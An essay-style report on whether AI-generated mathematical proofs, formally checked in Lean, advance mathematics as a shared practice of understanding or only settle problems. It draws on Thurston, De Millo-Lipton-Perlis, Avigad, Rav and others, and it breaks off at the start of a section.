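# Does AI theorem proving advance mathematics as a collective practice, or only solve problems?

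## What is a machine-made proof, and what is in dispute?

AI theorem proving is the use of AI systems to find mathematical proofs, with varying amounts of human direction. A proof is an argument showing that a statement follows from things mathematicians already accept. For most of the history of mathematics, people both found and checked proofs. In 2026 computers took over a large share of both jobs, and some of the new proofs became public before anyone had read them through. Few mathematicians now doubt that the computer-checked proofs are correct. The dispute is over what such proofs are worth to mathematics as something people do together.

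AI models moved from contest problems to famous open problems in about sixteen months. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students whose questions all have known answers. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to put ten research-level questions to their models, which solved more than half of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. By the summer, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports, AI models were offering proofs of decades-old conjectures (statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved) almost every week. In September OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October the company released 722 manuscripts at once. In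 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of computer code.

### Informal and formal proof

A mathematician might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even as follows. Let *a* and *b* be even. Then *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m* for some whole numbers *k* and *m*, so *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which is twice a whole number and therefore even.

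This is an informal proof, an argument written for mathematicians that leaves out steps an expert can supply. Even this short proof takes the factor 2 outside the bracket without naming the rule that permits it, and assumes that *k* + *m* is a whole number. Research papers leave much wider gaps, which readers fill using years of training.

A formal proof has no gaps, because it is written in a fixed logical language so that a program can check every step. The idea is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition: a proof is a list of statements in which each entry is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, one of the form *A* and the other of the form "*A* implies *B*", which together yield *B*. The last entry is the theorem. Checking such a list takes patience and no insight. Writing one by hand for a serious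 theorem is hopeless, since the list would be enormous, and so people use a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Most of the cases of 2026 involve Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. In Lean the theorem about even numbers can look like this:

```lean
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
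    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so `ha` labels the assumption that some *k* exists with *a* = 2*k*, and the third line is the claim that some *n* exists with *a* + *b* = 2*n*. The proof begins after `by`. The two `obtain` lines take *k* and *m* out of the assumptions. The last line gives *k* + *m* as the required number, replaces *a* and *b* by 2*k* and 2*m*, and applies `Nat.mul_add`, which is Lean's name for the rule that the informal proof used without stating.

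The person who wrote these lines chose to follow the human argument. Lean also has a command that searches its library for a ready-made proof. For an introductory guide, the Berlin research institute ZIB (2024) ran it on the same theorem and got a single line. That line relies on a library fact about when a sum is even and shows none of the reasoning with 2*k* and 2*m*. Lean accepts both versions, but a reader who wants to know why the theorem holds would much prefer the longer one.

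### The kernel and the library

A user types a kind of shorthand into Lean, which expands it into a proof with every step spelled out. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects each step. The commands that produce the steps may contain mistakes, and so may the work of the person or AI system using them, but the kernel still checks the resulting proof, which limits how much anyone has to trust. Lean can also export the finished proof so that other people can run their own checkers on it.

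Authors using Lean can build on theorems already proved instead of starting from the axioms each time. The main shared library of definitions and theorems is Mathlib, which volunteers and staff maintain. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Introduction to Lean* puts it at about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in 2026, and Lean (2026) counts more than 750 contributors. The library covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of what graduate students learn. To use one of its theorems, an author cites it by name, as the example above cites `Nat.mul_add`. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that the author can do this with full confidence and without understanding the theorem's proof, because Lean checks that the theorem applies. People were already relying on formal libraries in this way before AI systems were writing proofs of any importance.

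Until recently, people wrote nearly all formal proofs themselves, slowly. Autoformalization, in which AI translates informal mathematics into a formal language, became practical during 2026. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes it as "far from trivial" in February, when it produced very poor code, and as open to anyone with a leading AI model by November. Taylor had learned enough Lean in about ten hours of classes to check that the formal versions of the papers were right.

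Taylor uses the same software for different purposes. When the question is only whether a theorem is correct, a model writes the code with little human input. To explore how the parts of a long proof fit together, Taylor guides the definitions and statements and leaves the rest to the model. Taylor thinks the deepest understanding comes from people formalizing a theorem themselves to Mathlib's standard, because they have to find the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it. The kernel can therefore accept a formal proof whether a lot of thought or very little went into it.

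### How AI systems find proofs

Current AI provers are built around a large language model that proposes an argument or the next step in one. Many of these proposals are wrong, so something has to check them.

Sometimes a person checks the model's output. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT about a question from 1983, whether a certain fast method for finding the lowest point of a function always converges to that point. The model kept producing incorrect proofs, but the steps before the error were often correct and useful. Ryu checked each answer and put the good parts into the next prompt. This process led to a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and of the full result a few days later.

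A program can do the sorting instead. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model writes short computer programs. The system ranks their output by score, varies the best programs and tries again. Terence Tao and three colleagues ran it on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine reports that it beat the best known answer on 23 and equalled it on 36. Scoring works where one answer is measurably better than another, as in packing points into a grid. Proofs in general are more naturally checked by a proof assistant such as Lean. The model writes a formal proof, Lean reports where it fails, and the model revises it.

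Larger systems divide the work among many agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a long task on their own. Some try different routes or different parts of the proof, and others criticise the attempts. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a system of this type that checks existing proofs. One set of agents translates a statistics paper into Lean result by result, a separate set reviews the translation, and Lean checks it. When given the uncorrected versions of three published papers that were later found to contain errors, the system located the known error in each.

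The amount of human direction behind machine-made proofs varies a great deal. According to a Quanta Magazine reporter cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge spent months guiding Anthropic's model Claude with expert prompts, while most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt each. Some systems write informal proofs, which a human has to judge, while others produce formal code, which might be checked only by a software kernel.

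### What "checked in Lean" means

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, set out what people should check before they say that a computer has verified a theorem. His blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 12 November 2026) lists four checks: whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

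A person needs to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. No positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. His version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ. This version is well-formed in Lean, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that made a statement too weak would be more dangerous, because Lean could accept a proof of it.

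The reading is short for famous old theorems but a serious job for others. In October the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it, presumably because a mistake in the list of groups would have made the theorem false. There are also plainer mismatches. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

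Compiling means running the code through Lean from start to finish, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean code can compile without proving the theorem it is supposed to prove. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and gives only a warning. An author could also add an extra axiom, or change a definition so that the statement becomes trivially true. A tool called `comparator` guards against this by comparing the theorem in the code with a trusted copy of the statement. Lean's reference manual recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including all AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

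Kernel bugs are rare but do occur. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did an independent checker called nanoda. The proof was invalid because, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, it relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The bug in nanoda had already been fixed in a newer version. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was less reassured, and knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

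Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is sound (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Breitner, who supervised the AI that wrote con-leche, had by December not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

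These checks can settle correctness about as firmly as anything in mathematics. The statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof a day after its release, goes through all four. None of them explains why a theorem is true, and they may not even confirm an explanation that comes with the code. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, the formal version can follow a different argument, in which case a successful check leaves the written proof untested.

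### Truth, method and shared understanding

Solving a problem can establish a truth, provide a reusable method, and give many people a shared understanding. The proof that the sum of two even numbers is even does all three. The method is to write each number as a multiple of 2 and take out the common factor, and this also works for multiples of 7. Anyone who has followed the short argument understands the result, meaning they can explain it, see why it holds, and use its ideas elsewhere.

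In harder mathematics, a proof can establish that a theorem is true without giving people a new method or a better understanding. If a theorem's only proof is a Lean file that nobody has read, people know the theorem is true and can cite it, but nobody has yet learned any new method the file contains. Understanding can also grow while a problem stays unsolved. Five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for the largest value of a quantity connected with the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. When they read the program it had written, they unexpectedly found that for certain deck sizes it built high-dimensional cubes inside a structure that mathematicians had studied for fifty years.

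Mathematicians can gain more than an answer from a machine's proof when they can read it, as with the cubes. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and two colleagues were studying how spheres can sit inside certain geometric spaces, and a Google system proved a simple case for them. They could follow the proof line by line, and in it they found a structure they had missed. They used that structure to work out how a much more general argument should go, and the system then filled in the details.

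The dispute is about proofs that do not come in that form, or that come faster than people can read them. One side holds that AI theorem proving advances mathematics because everyone can build on a settled question, and people can extract the method and the understanding later with AI's help. The other side holds that mathematics consists of what people understand together, so a proof nobody has followed solves a problem without advancing the practice.

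The dispute is partly about value, since people disagree about whether a truth that nobody understands counts as progress at all. The rest is a factual question about whether people go back to learn the method and understand the result after a machine has settled a problem, or move on to the next one.

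## What do mathematicians produce besides theorems?

Mathematicians were arguing about whether their subject consists of theorems or of shared understanding long before AI systems could prove anything difficult. Writers on AI still quote a 1994 essay by William Thurston, an American geometer who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had proposed a year earlier that mathematicians should separate proof from speculation, meaning conjectures, educated guesses and arguments that make a statement plausible without establishing it. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, said they wanted to celebrate speculation, as long as its authors admitted that it was incomplete.

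Thurston was one of the living mathematicians Jaffe and Quinn had used as examples. They complained that he had never fully published the proof of a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces, and that for many researchers it had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" (quoted in Harriss and Stange, *Mathematical Illustration*, 2026).

### The model Thurston rejected

Thurston began *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He chose this over the question of how mathematicians prove theorems because that question assumes that progress consists of proving them.

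In the popular picture of mathematics, which William Thurston called the definition-theorem-proof model, mathematicians start from a few basic structures and some axioms about them. They can state the important questions about these structures as formal propositions, and their task is to find a chain of deductions from the axioms to each proposition or its denial. An AI prover does this task when it receives a formal statement and searches for a proof, so if the model were complete, there would be little left to debate about whether AI theorem proving advances mathematics.

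Thurston thought the definition-theorem-proof model of mathematics was incomplete because it does not explain where the questions come from. Jaffe and Quinn's speculation would supply them, but he thought the model would still miss the purpose of the work, which is to help people think more clearly and effectively. He pointed out that people new to computers often print a table of the first 10,000 primes, then find they didn't really want it, because they wanted understanding rather than a collection of answers. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem also reflected a wish for a proof that people could follow.

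He also tried out a deliberately circular definition, in which mathematics includes the natural numbers, geometry and whatever mathematicians study, and mathematicians are the humans who advance human understanding of mathematics. Under this definition, a theorem that no person studies is not yet part of mathematics. The definition therefore assumes much of what is now in dispute, and someone who thinks an unread theorem is already progress has no reason to accept it.

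### Seven ways to think about a derivative

Thurston's main example of understanding was the derivative, which measures how fast the value of a function changes. The function *f*(*x*) = *x*² has derivative 6 at *x* = 3. Thurston listed seven ways of thinking about derivatives, and each of them gives this answer:

- **Infinitesimal:** the ratio of an infinitely small change in *x*² to the change in *x* that causes it. Increasing *x* from 3 to 3 + *dx* adds 6*dx* + (*dx*)² to the value. Dividing by *dx* gives 6 + *dx*, and *dx* is too small to matter.
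- **Symbolic:** the rule that turns *x*ⁿ into *nx*ⁿ⁻¹. It turns *x*² into 2*x*, which is 6 at *x* = 3.
- **Logical:** for every positive number ε there is a positive number δ such that the ratio of the changes is within ε of 6 whenever the change in *x* is smaller than δ and not zero. The ratio is 6 plus the change in *x*, so δ = ε works.
- **Geometric:** the slope of the line that touches the graph at the point (3, 9).
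- **Rate:** the speed, after 3 seconds, of an object that travels *t*² metres in *t* seconds.
- **Approximation:** the best straight-line approximation near the point, here 9 + 6(*x* − 3). At *x* = 3.01 this gives 9.06, and the true value is 9.0601.
- **Microscopic:** what the graph looks like under stronger and stronger magnification, which is a straight line of slope 6.

Thurston remembered learning each of these ways of thinking about the derivative as something new and working to reconcile it with the others. He then skipped to number 37 on his list, a sentence in the language of advanced geometry that would baffle most students, to show that the list has no natural end.

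He meant these as different ways of thinking about the derivative, not as rival definitions, and he argued that the differences between them start to disappear when an author turns them into precise formal definitions. A proof assistant could check theorems about derivatives using the logical version alone, but someone who wants to explain speed to a student, or to guess what happens on a curved surface, needs some of the others.

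### Knowledge in people's minds

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston did not understand what counted as a proof. Papers relied on results that everyone in the field accepted, some of them unwritten. He was suspicious of this at first, but when he asked about a result, people could explain why it held or send him to someone who could. They also knew which published theorems were false. He concluded that a mathematical community holds its knowledge mainly in its members' minds and their contact with one another, and that written documents support this knowledge.

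Mathematical ideas spread quickly among close colleagues and slowly beyond them. Thurston estimated that one expert can often explain a major new proof to another in the same subfield within minutes, while a lecture on it takes an hour and a paper of 15 or 20 pages takes hours or days to read. In conversation people draw, gesture and ask about whatever confuses them. An author has to translate ideas into symbols, and the reader has to translate them back, which mathematicians from a neighbouring subfield may be unable to do.

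Thurston also thought that mathematicians are not very good at checking proofs for formal correctness but are good at noticing weak points in the ideas. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, then only months old, which experts came to believe because of its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. He was not asking for lower standards, and he called the project of formalizing mathematics by computer very worthwhile. He expected programs for it to become standard tools for mathematicians.

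### Two fields, two outcomes

Thurston supported his argument with two episodes from his own career. One concerns foliations, which are ways of filling a space with infinitely thin layers, like the pages of a book that may curve and twist. The subject was lively around 1970, and *W. P. Thurston and French Mathematics* (Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, 2019) describes France as its world centre, with a strong group at Orsay, near Paris. Within four or five years Thurston had solved all the major open problems and found the exact condition for a space to have a foliation.

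People then left the field. Thurston heard that mathematicians were advising one another not to go into foliations because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying the subject. The Orsay group eventually disappeared.

He gave two reasons for this. First, his papers depended on background he had picked up from other people and never written down, and newcomers found the proofs very hard to learn. Second, he had assumed that people wanted answers, meaning powerful theorems they could apply. He came to think that they wanted to understand the subject for themselves, and that they also needed theorems of their own to prove, since mathematicians build careers on proving them.

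Thurston handled his next subject, three-dimensional manifolds, differently. These are spaces that look like ordinary space near each point but may connect up with themselves in complicated ways. In the 1970s he conjectured that every such space divides into pieces, each with one of eight standard geometries, and he proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds. Most topologists were unprepared for the idea because it relied on hyperbolic geometry, which they regarded as an obscure side branch.

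Thurston put most of his effort into teaching people the background. He wrote notes alongside a graduate course and posted them every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Groups around the world ran seminars on them. Readers typically told him that the notes were beautiful but their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. In 1980 he took part in a summer workshop at Bowdoin College for mathematicians from several fields. He could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour with analysts, and for other parts it was the other way round.

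Thurston held back some proofs he knew, which left others room to prove and publish those theorems. By 1994 many mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject, and some had found new proofs of his theorem using concepts that led to further mathematics. Thurston did not expect anyone to prove the full geometrization conjecture by extending his argument, and Grigory Perelman proved it in 2002 by a different route.

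These episodes show that important theorems do not always make a field grow. The foliation theorems were correct, a person had written the proofs, and experts accepted them, yet mathematicians left the field. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos independently confirm that the field stagnated and that the Orsay group broke up.

The causes are much harder to establish. People may have left foliations because Thurston had solved all the major problems and few good ones were left. Thurston denied this, saying that many interesting and approachable questions remained, and he had called for further work in his 1976 paper on the subject. But he was judging his own effect on a field from memory. The two subjects also differed in ways besides how he explained them. The work on three-dimensional spaces gave people a major unsolved conjecture to work toward, and Thurston was already famous by the time he was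 sending out notes. Either of these could have drawn people in without the mailing list.

Thurston got almost no response to the papers containing the substance of his proof, and few people worked through the harder parts of the notes until much later. Most mathematicians quickly accepted the theorem and began to quote it, relying on the available documents and on the judgment of experts who had talked to him. This was useful to them, but it makes citations of a theorem weak evidence that people have learned its proof.

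### How people come to trust a proof

Thurston's remarks about reliability had a more combative forerunner in De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). The paper attacked program verification, the attempt to prove formally that computer programs do what they should. Supporters of verification wanted programming to become more like mathematics. De Millo and colleagues replied that mathematicians do not get their confidence from formal logic. A proof, they wrote, is a message, and people come to trust it through what they do with it.

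As they described the process, a mathematician first tries out a new proof on colleagues. If they find it interesting and believable, the author circulates a draft and later submits a polished version to a journal, where referees read it. Readers who accept the proof restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other subjects. Paul Cohen's technique of forcing, from set theory, went through this process. Hardly anyone understood it in 1964, but other mathematicians then recast it in algebraic terms and linked it to more familiar ideas in logic, and it became standard material for graduate students.

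The process can also settle disagreements. An American and a Japanese group once announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider only after a third team produced another proof that supported the American result.

De Millo and colleagues argued that formal verifications could never go through this process because they are long, shallow and unreadable, so nobody would explain one to a friend or borrow an idea from it. They concluded that people could only believe a verification blindly or not at all, and they expected formal verification to fail.

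The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra criticized an early version of the paper in a scathing note, *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He agreed that communication is essential to mathematics, but said the paper made verifications seem unfit for it by considering only ugly ones. He thought it misleading to contrast "formal" with "understandable", because a good formal treatment is the most concise way to record and communicate an argument. Leslie Lamport, in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, said the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification.

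The philosopher James Fetzer objected in 1988 that *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* confused proofs with sketches of proofs. According to Barwise's summary in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer held that most of what journals print is a sketch, and that the social process serves to find out which sketches correspond to genuine formal proofs. On this view, colleagues who read and discuss a proof detect its correctness, which does not depend on them.

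The prediction that verification would fail has not held up well. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) already cited formal proofs about hardware, compilers and parts of operating systems. They repeated a comparison from 1979 with compilers, which people trust even though nobody reads the machine code they produce. They accepted that proof is a social activity, but thought formal checking could help people collaborate. They also warned that a simple statement may have no simple proof, so insisting on elegance could mean giving up on some truths.

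Since then, proof assistants have done for mathematics what De Millo and colleagues thought impossible for programs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release, without the long process of retelling and reuse that the 1979 paper describes. The paper's point about what readers get from a proof besides confidence still stands. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, admitted mixed feelings about the paper but held that proofs must explain. His example was Maryna Viazovska's proof of how to pack spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions. Several people understood it within days, and within a week she and four others had adapted her method to 24 dimensions.

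DeMillo and Lipton (2026), two of the three original authors, returned to the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a response to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. They say that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof at all, and that checking it yields a single bit of information, verified or not. This goes too far, because one bit is enough for someone who only needs to rely on the theorem, as many people relied on Thurston's. Some machine proofs are also readable. Vakil and his colleagues read one line by line and found a structure in it that they could use.

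### Do documents come second?

Jaffe and Quinn accepted much of what Thurston said about communication and teaching but disagreed with him about research. They argued that understanding has several levels, and that Thurston had described the one a teacher wants to give students, which lets them appreciate a subject but usually not apply or develop it. They said traditional papers are a poor introduction to a subject but complete a mathematician's mastery of it. In their view, Thurston could do without such papers because he was exceptionally able, and he should be careful about assuming that others could.

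Jaffe and Quinn were also thinking of people who cannot ask an expert in person. Mathematicians far from the main research centres depend on the literature, and so does everyone in later generations. In foliations, the shared background was in people's heads, and much of it became inaccessible when they moved on. Jaffe and Quinn could have used this as an argument for better documents.

They also used Thurston's Fermat example against him. By December 1993 the details of Wiles's proof were still inconclusive, and the experts who believed it had been careful to say that only the details could be authoritative. They concluded that "the written documents really are primary". Wiles repaired the proof the following year. The experts had been right about the main ideas, but only close work on the details exposed the gap. The episode partly supports both sides, since documents can be primary for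 deciding what is true while conversation remains the main way people learn why it is true.

Thurston's fame has made it easy to forget that he was one party to an argument. Harriss and Stange pass on a warning from Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, who object in their 2020 paper *As Thurston says?* that writers take him out of context and, more generally, describe mathematics through a handful of famous names. Thurston wrote his essay partly to defend his own work against the charge that he had left a proof unfinished. In it he also questions the assumption that mathematicians share one settled theory and practice of proof. It is therefore odd to cite him as the authority on what all mathematicians want.

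William Thurston's best-known remark about formal proofs dates from 1994, when formal proofs of serious theorems were out of reach. He wrote that humanly understandable proofs are "what is most important to us" and quite different from formal proofs, which he called mostly irrelevant "for the present". The remark is evidence of what he valued, but he had seen nothing like the proofs of 2026.

### Understanding as ability

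Thurston did not define understanding and said it is hard to observe even in oneself. Without a definition, nobody could test whether a machine's proof had improved anyone's understanding. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) proposes that understanding a piece of mathematics means having certain abilities to reason with it.

His opening example is a theorem with two proofs. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product 65 is 7² + 4². The proof by school algebra writes the numbers as *a*² + *b*² and *c*² + *d*², multiplies them out, adds and subtracts 2*abcd*, and regroups the terms:

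(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Every step is correct, but it is hard to see why anyone would think of adding and subtracting 2*abcd*.

The other proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1. The norm of *a* + *bi* is *a*² + *b*², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, so if *x* is the norm of α and *y* is the norm of β, then *xy* is the norm of αβ and therefore a sum of two squares.

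A reader of this proof can use the Gaussian integers to see why 65 is also 8² + 1². Multiplying 2 + *i* by 3 + 2*i* gives 4 + 7*i*, while multiplying it by 3 − 2*i*, which has the same norm, gives 8 − *i*. The reader can also replace *i* with the square root of −2, and the same argument then shows that the product of two numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*² also has that form. Someone who had only checked the algebra would find it much harder to discover this second theorem.

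Avigad concludes from cases like this that understanding a proof includes being able not only to justify each step but also to find the proof and others like it. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had similarly argued that readers want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. For Avigad, understanding a concept, such as that of a group, means being able to state the definition, recognise examples, tell different kinds apart and apply the theorems. The abilities required vary with the context, since people expect more of an expert than of a student, and Avigad thinks this vagueness reflects how people talk about concepts.

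Avigad uses the same idea to explain how people can judge a proof correct without formalizing it. Many philosophers hold what this report calls the Standard View, that an informal proof is correct when someone could turn it into a formal one. But a formal proof may be enormously long, and a single error invalidates it, so it is unclear how someone who reads a ten-page informal proof could be confident that a formal version exists. Avigad's answer is that readers become confident by understanding the proof rather than by checking it formally.

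A student can learn to carry out a procedure without grasping it, which is an objection to defining understanding by ability. Because of such cases, researchers in mathematics education distinguish procedural from conceptual knowledge. Avigad replies that a good list of abilities would include using an idea in unfamiliar settings, which a student who has only been drilled cannot do. His account also explains Jaffe and Quinn's levels of understanding, because appreciating a theorem and extending it require different abilities.

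The account applies to communities as well as individuals. Avigad suggests that people who say a result advanced understanding of an old problem can explain what they mean by describing what others have since been able to do with it. Riemann's work on the zeta function counts as an advance partly because it enabled two later mathematicians to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. For a machine-made proof, the corresponding evidence would be theorems people have proved with its method, or errors and generalisations they can now find.

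Thurston was asking about people, but Avigad sets aside how the abilities arise, so students, communities, computer algorithms and neural networks could all have them. By this standard, an AI system that can explain its proof and adapt it to new problems understands the proof to some degree, even if no person does. If a mathematician can use a method only by asking an AI system to apply it, Avigad could credit the understanding to the two together, while Thurston would presumably want to know what the mathematician had learned.

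## Does a correct proof that nobody understands add to mathematics?

William Thurston thought mathematicians wanted understanding more than answers, but he never argued that a correct proof nobody reads is worthless. Other writers have come close to arguing that, starting from a 1999 thought experiment.

### Rav's oracle

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, Yehuda Rav imagined a computer called PYTHIAGORA that immediately and infallibly answers "true" or "false" to any properly stated mathematical problem. No such computer can exist. In the 1920s logicians looked for a general method of deciding mathematical questions, which one writer of the time expected to turn all of mathematics into "one enormous triviality" (quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*). Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the method is impossible. Rav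 set this aside to ask what mathematicians would lose if they had the computer.

If people proved theorems only to find out what is true, they would lose nothing by making conjectures and leaving the rest to a machine. Rav thought this would be the end of mathematics. Its essence, he wrote, "resides in inventing methods, tools, strategies and concepts", and people invent these while looking for proofs. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (Pelc, 2014) quotes Rav's view that mathematicians study proofs as experimenters study one another's procedures, to pick up ideas for their own work.

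Sums of squares show what the oracle's answers would leave out. The oracle would confirm that the product of two sums of two squares is always a sum of two squares. It would answer "false" to the same claim about three squares, because 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0², but no three squares add up to 15. A mathematician would then have two correct answers but no idea why two squares differ from three. The proof with Gaussian integers points to the reason, which is that pairs of numbers, unlike triples, have a multiplication under which norms multiply.

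Mathematicians also behave as Rav would expect. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026), the logician Ali Enayat observes that they keep looking for new proofs of theorems they already know. A second proof can be worth more than the first, according to Enayat, because it removes an unnecessary assumption, connects two fields or makes a mysterious result intelligible. This suggests that mathematicians want more from a proof than confirmation that the theorem is true.

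Thomas Tymoczko had told a similar story in 1979. A community of Martian mathematicians includes a genius named Simon, who proves many results and states others without proof, until the other Martians accept "Simon says" as a kind of proof. Aberdein (2018), in *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof*, finds different objections in the two stories. Tymoczko was worried about authority, because the Martians take Simon's word for his results. People can have good grounds for trusting a computer, but Rav's objection applies even when everyone has such grounds, since people would still want proofs that explain. Lean's kernel and its independent checkers therefore largely answer Tymoczko's worry but not Rav's.

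Rav's oracle is closer to an AI prover than it looks, because a user could extract whole proofs from it. The user would ask whether a theorem has a Lean proof of under a million characters. If it does, the user would then ask whether the shortest one (or the first in alphabetical order, if several tie) begins with a character from the first half of the character set. Seven questions, each halving the remaining options, would identify one character out of 128, so a proof of 1,000 characters would take about 7,000 questions. The user would then have a correct proof that no one had searched for and perhaps no one could follow.

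So Rav's mathematicians could still have proofs, but they would miss the search and whatever they would have invented along the way. Enayat thinks that today's AI systems already offer more than the oracle, since they also suggest lemmas, analogies and alternative explanations. Rav was probably right that people have found most methods so far by searching for proofs themselves, but they can also learn a method from a search that a machine carried out, as Vakil and his colleagues did with the proof from Google's system.

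### The Standard View

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), the philosopher James Owen Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson build Rav's point into a general argument. They claim that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value, meaning fitness for the jobs that proofs do in mathematical practice. They call a proof correct if someone could turn it into a formal one.

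They argue against the Standard View, which defines correctness in the same way. Its defenders disagree about how close the informal and formal proofs have to be. Yacin Hamami requires the translation from informal to formal to be routine. Jody Azzouni requires only that an informal proof indicate that some formal proof exists, and he thinks this explains why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are correct. Jeremy Avigad holds that judging a proof correct is in effect judging that a formal proof exists, whether or not the reader thinks of it that way.

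Critics reply that this is not what mathematicians are doing. Michael Detlefsen pointed out that they rarely formalize their proofs or write them in a way that makes formalization easy. Fenner Tanswell argued that one informal proof usually has many formal versions, and *Accepted proofs* (2023) asks which of them is supposed to be correct. In a 2006 online survey, reported in *Formalizability and Knowledge Ascriptions in Mathematical Practice*, Wilhelmus asked 76 mathematicians when they would say that someone knows a theorem, and concluded that whether a proof could be formalized played no major role in their answers. The sample was small, and all the respondents were readers of internet newsgroups who chose to take part.

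In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) aims to keep formal proof as the standard of correctness while explaining how people who never write formal proofs can reliably meet it. If an informal argument can be formalized in many ways, readers are less likely to be wrong in thinking that a formal version exists, and small slips matter less. In the published version, Avigad (2021) treats ordinary mathematical texts as approximations to a formal ideal. A standard can govern a practice even if nobody applies it directly, much as a builder can put up a vertical wall without knowing the definition of a right angle.

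Weatherall and Wolfson read the Standard View as making a larger claim, that informal proofs get their epistemic value from the existence of formal ones. They think this claim underlies much of the enthusiasm for automated mathematics. If proofs were valuable because they were correct, a machine that reliably produced correct proofs would reliably produce value, and a faster machine would produce more of it.

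### Correct proofs without value

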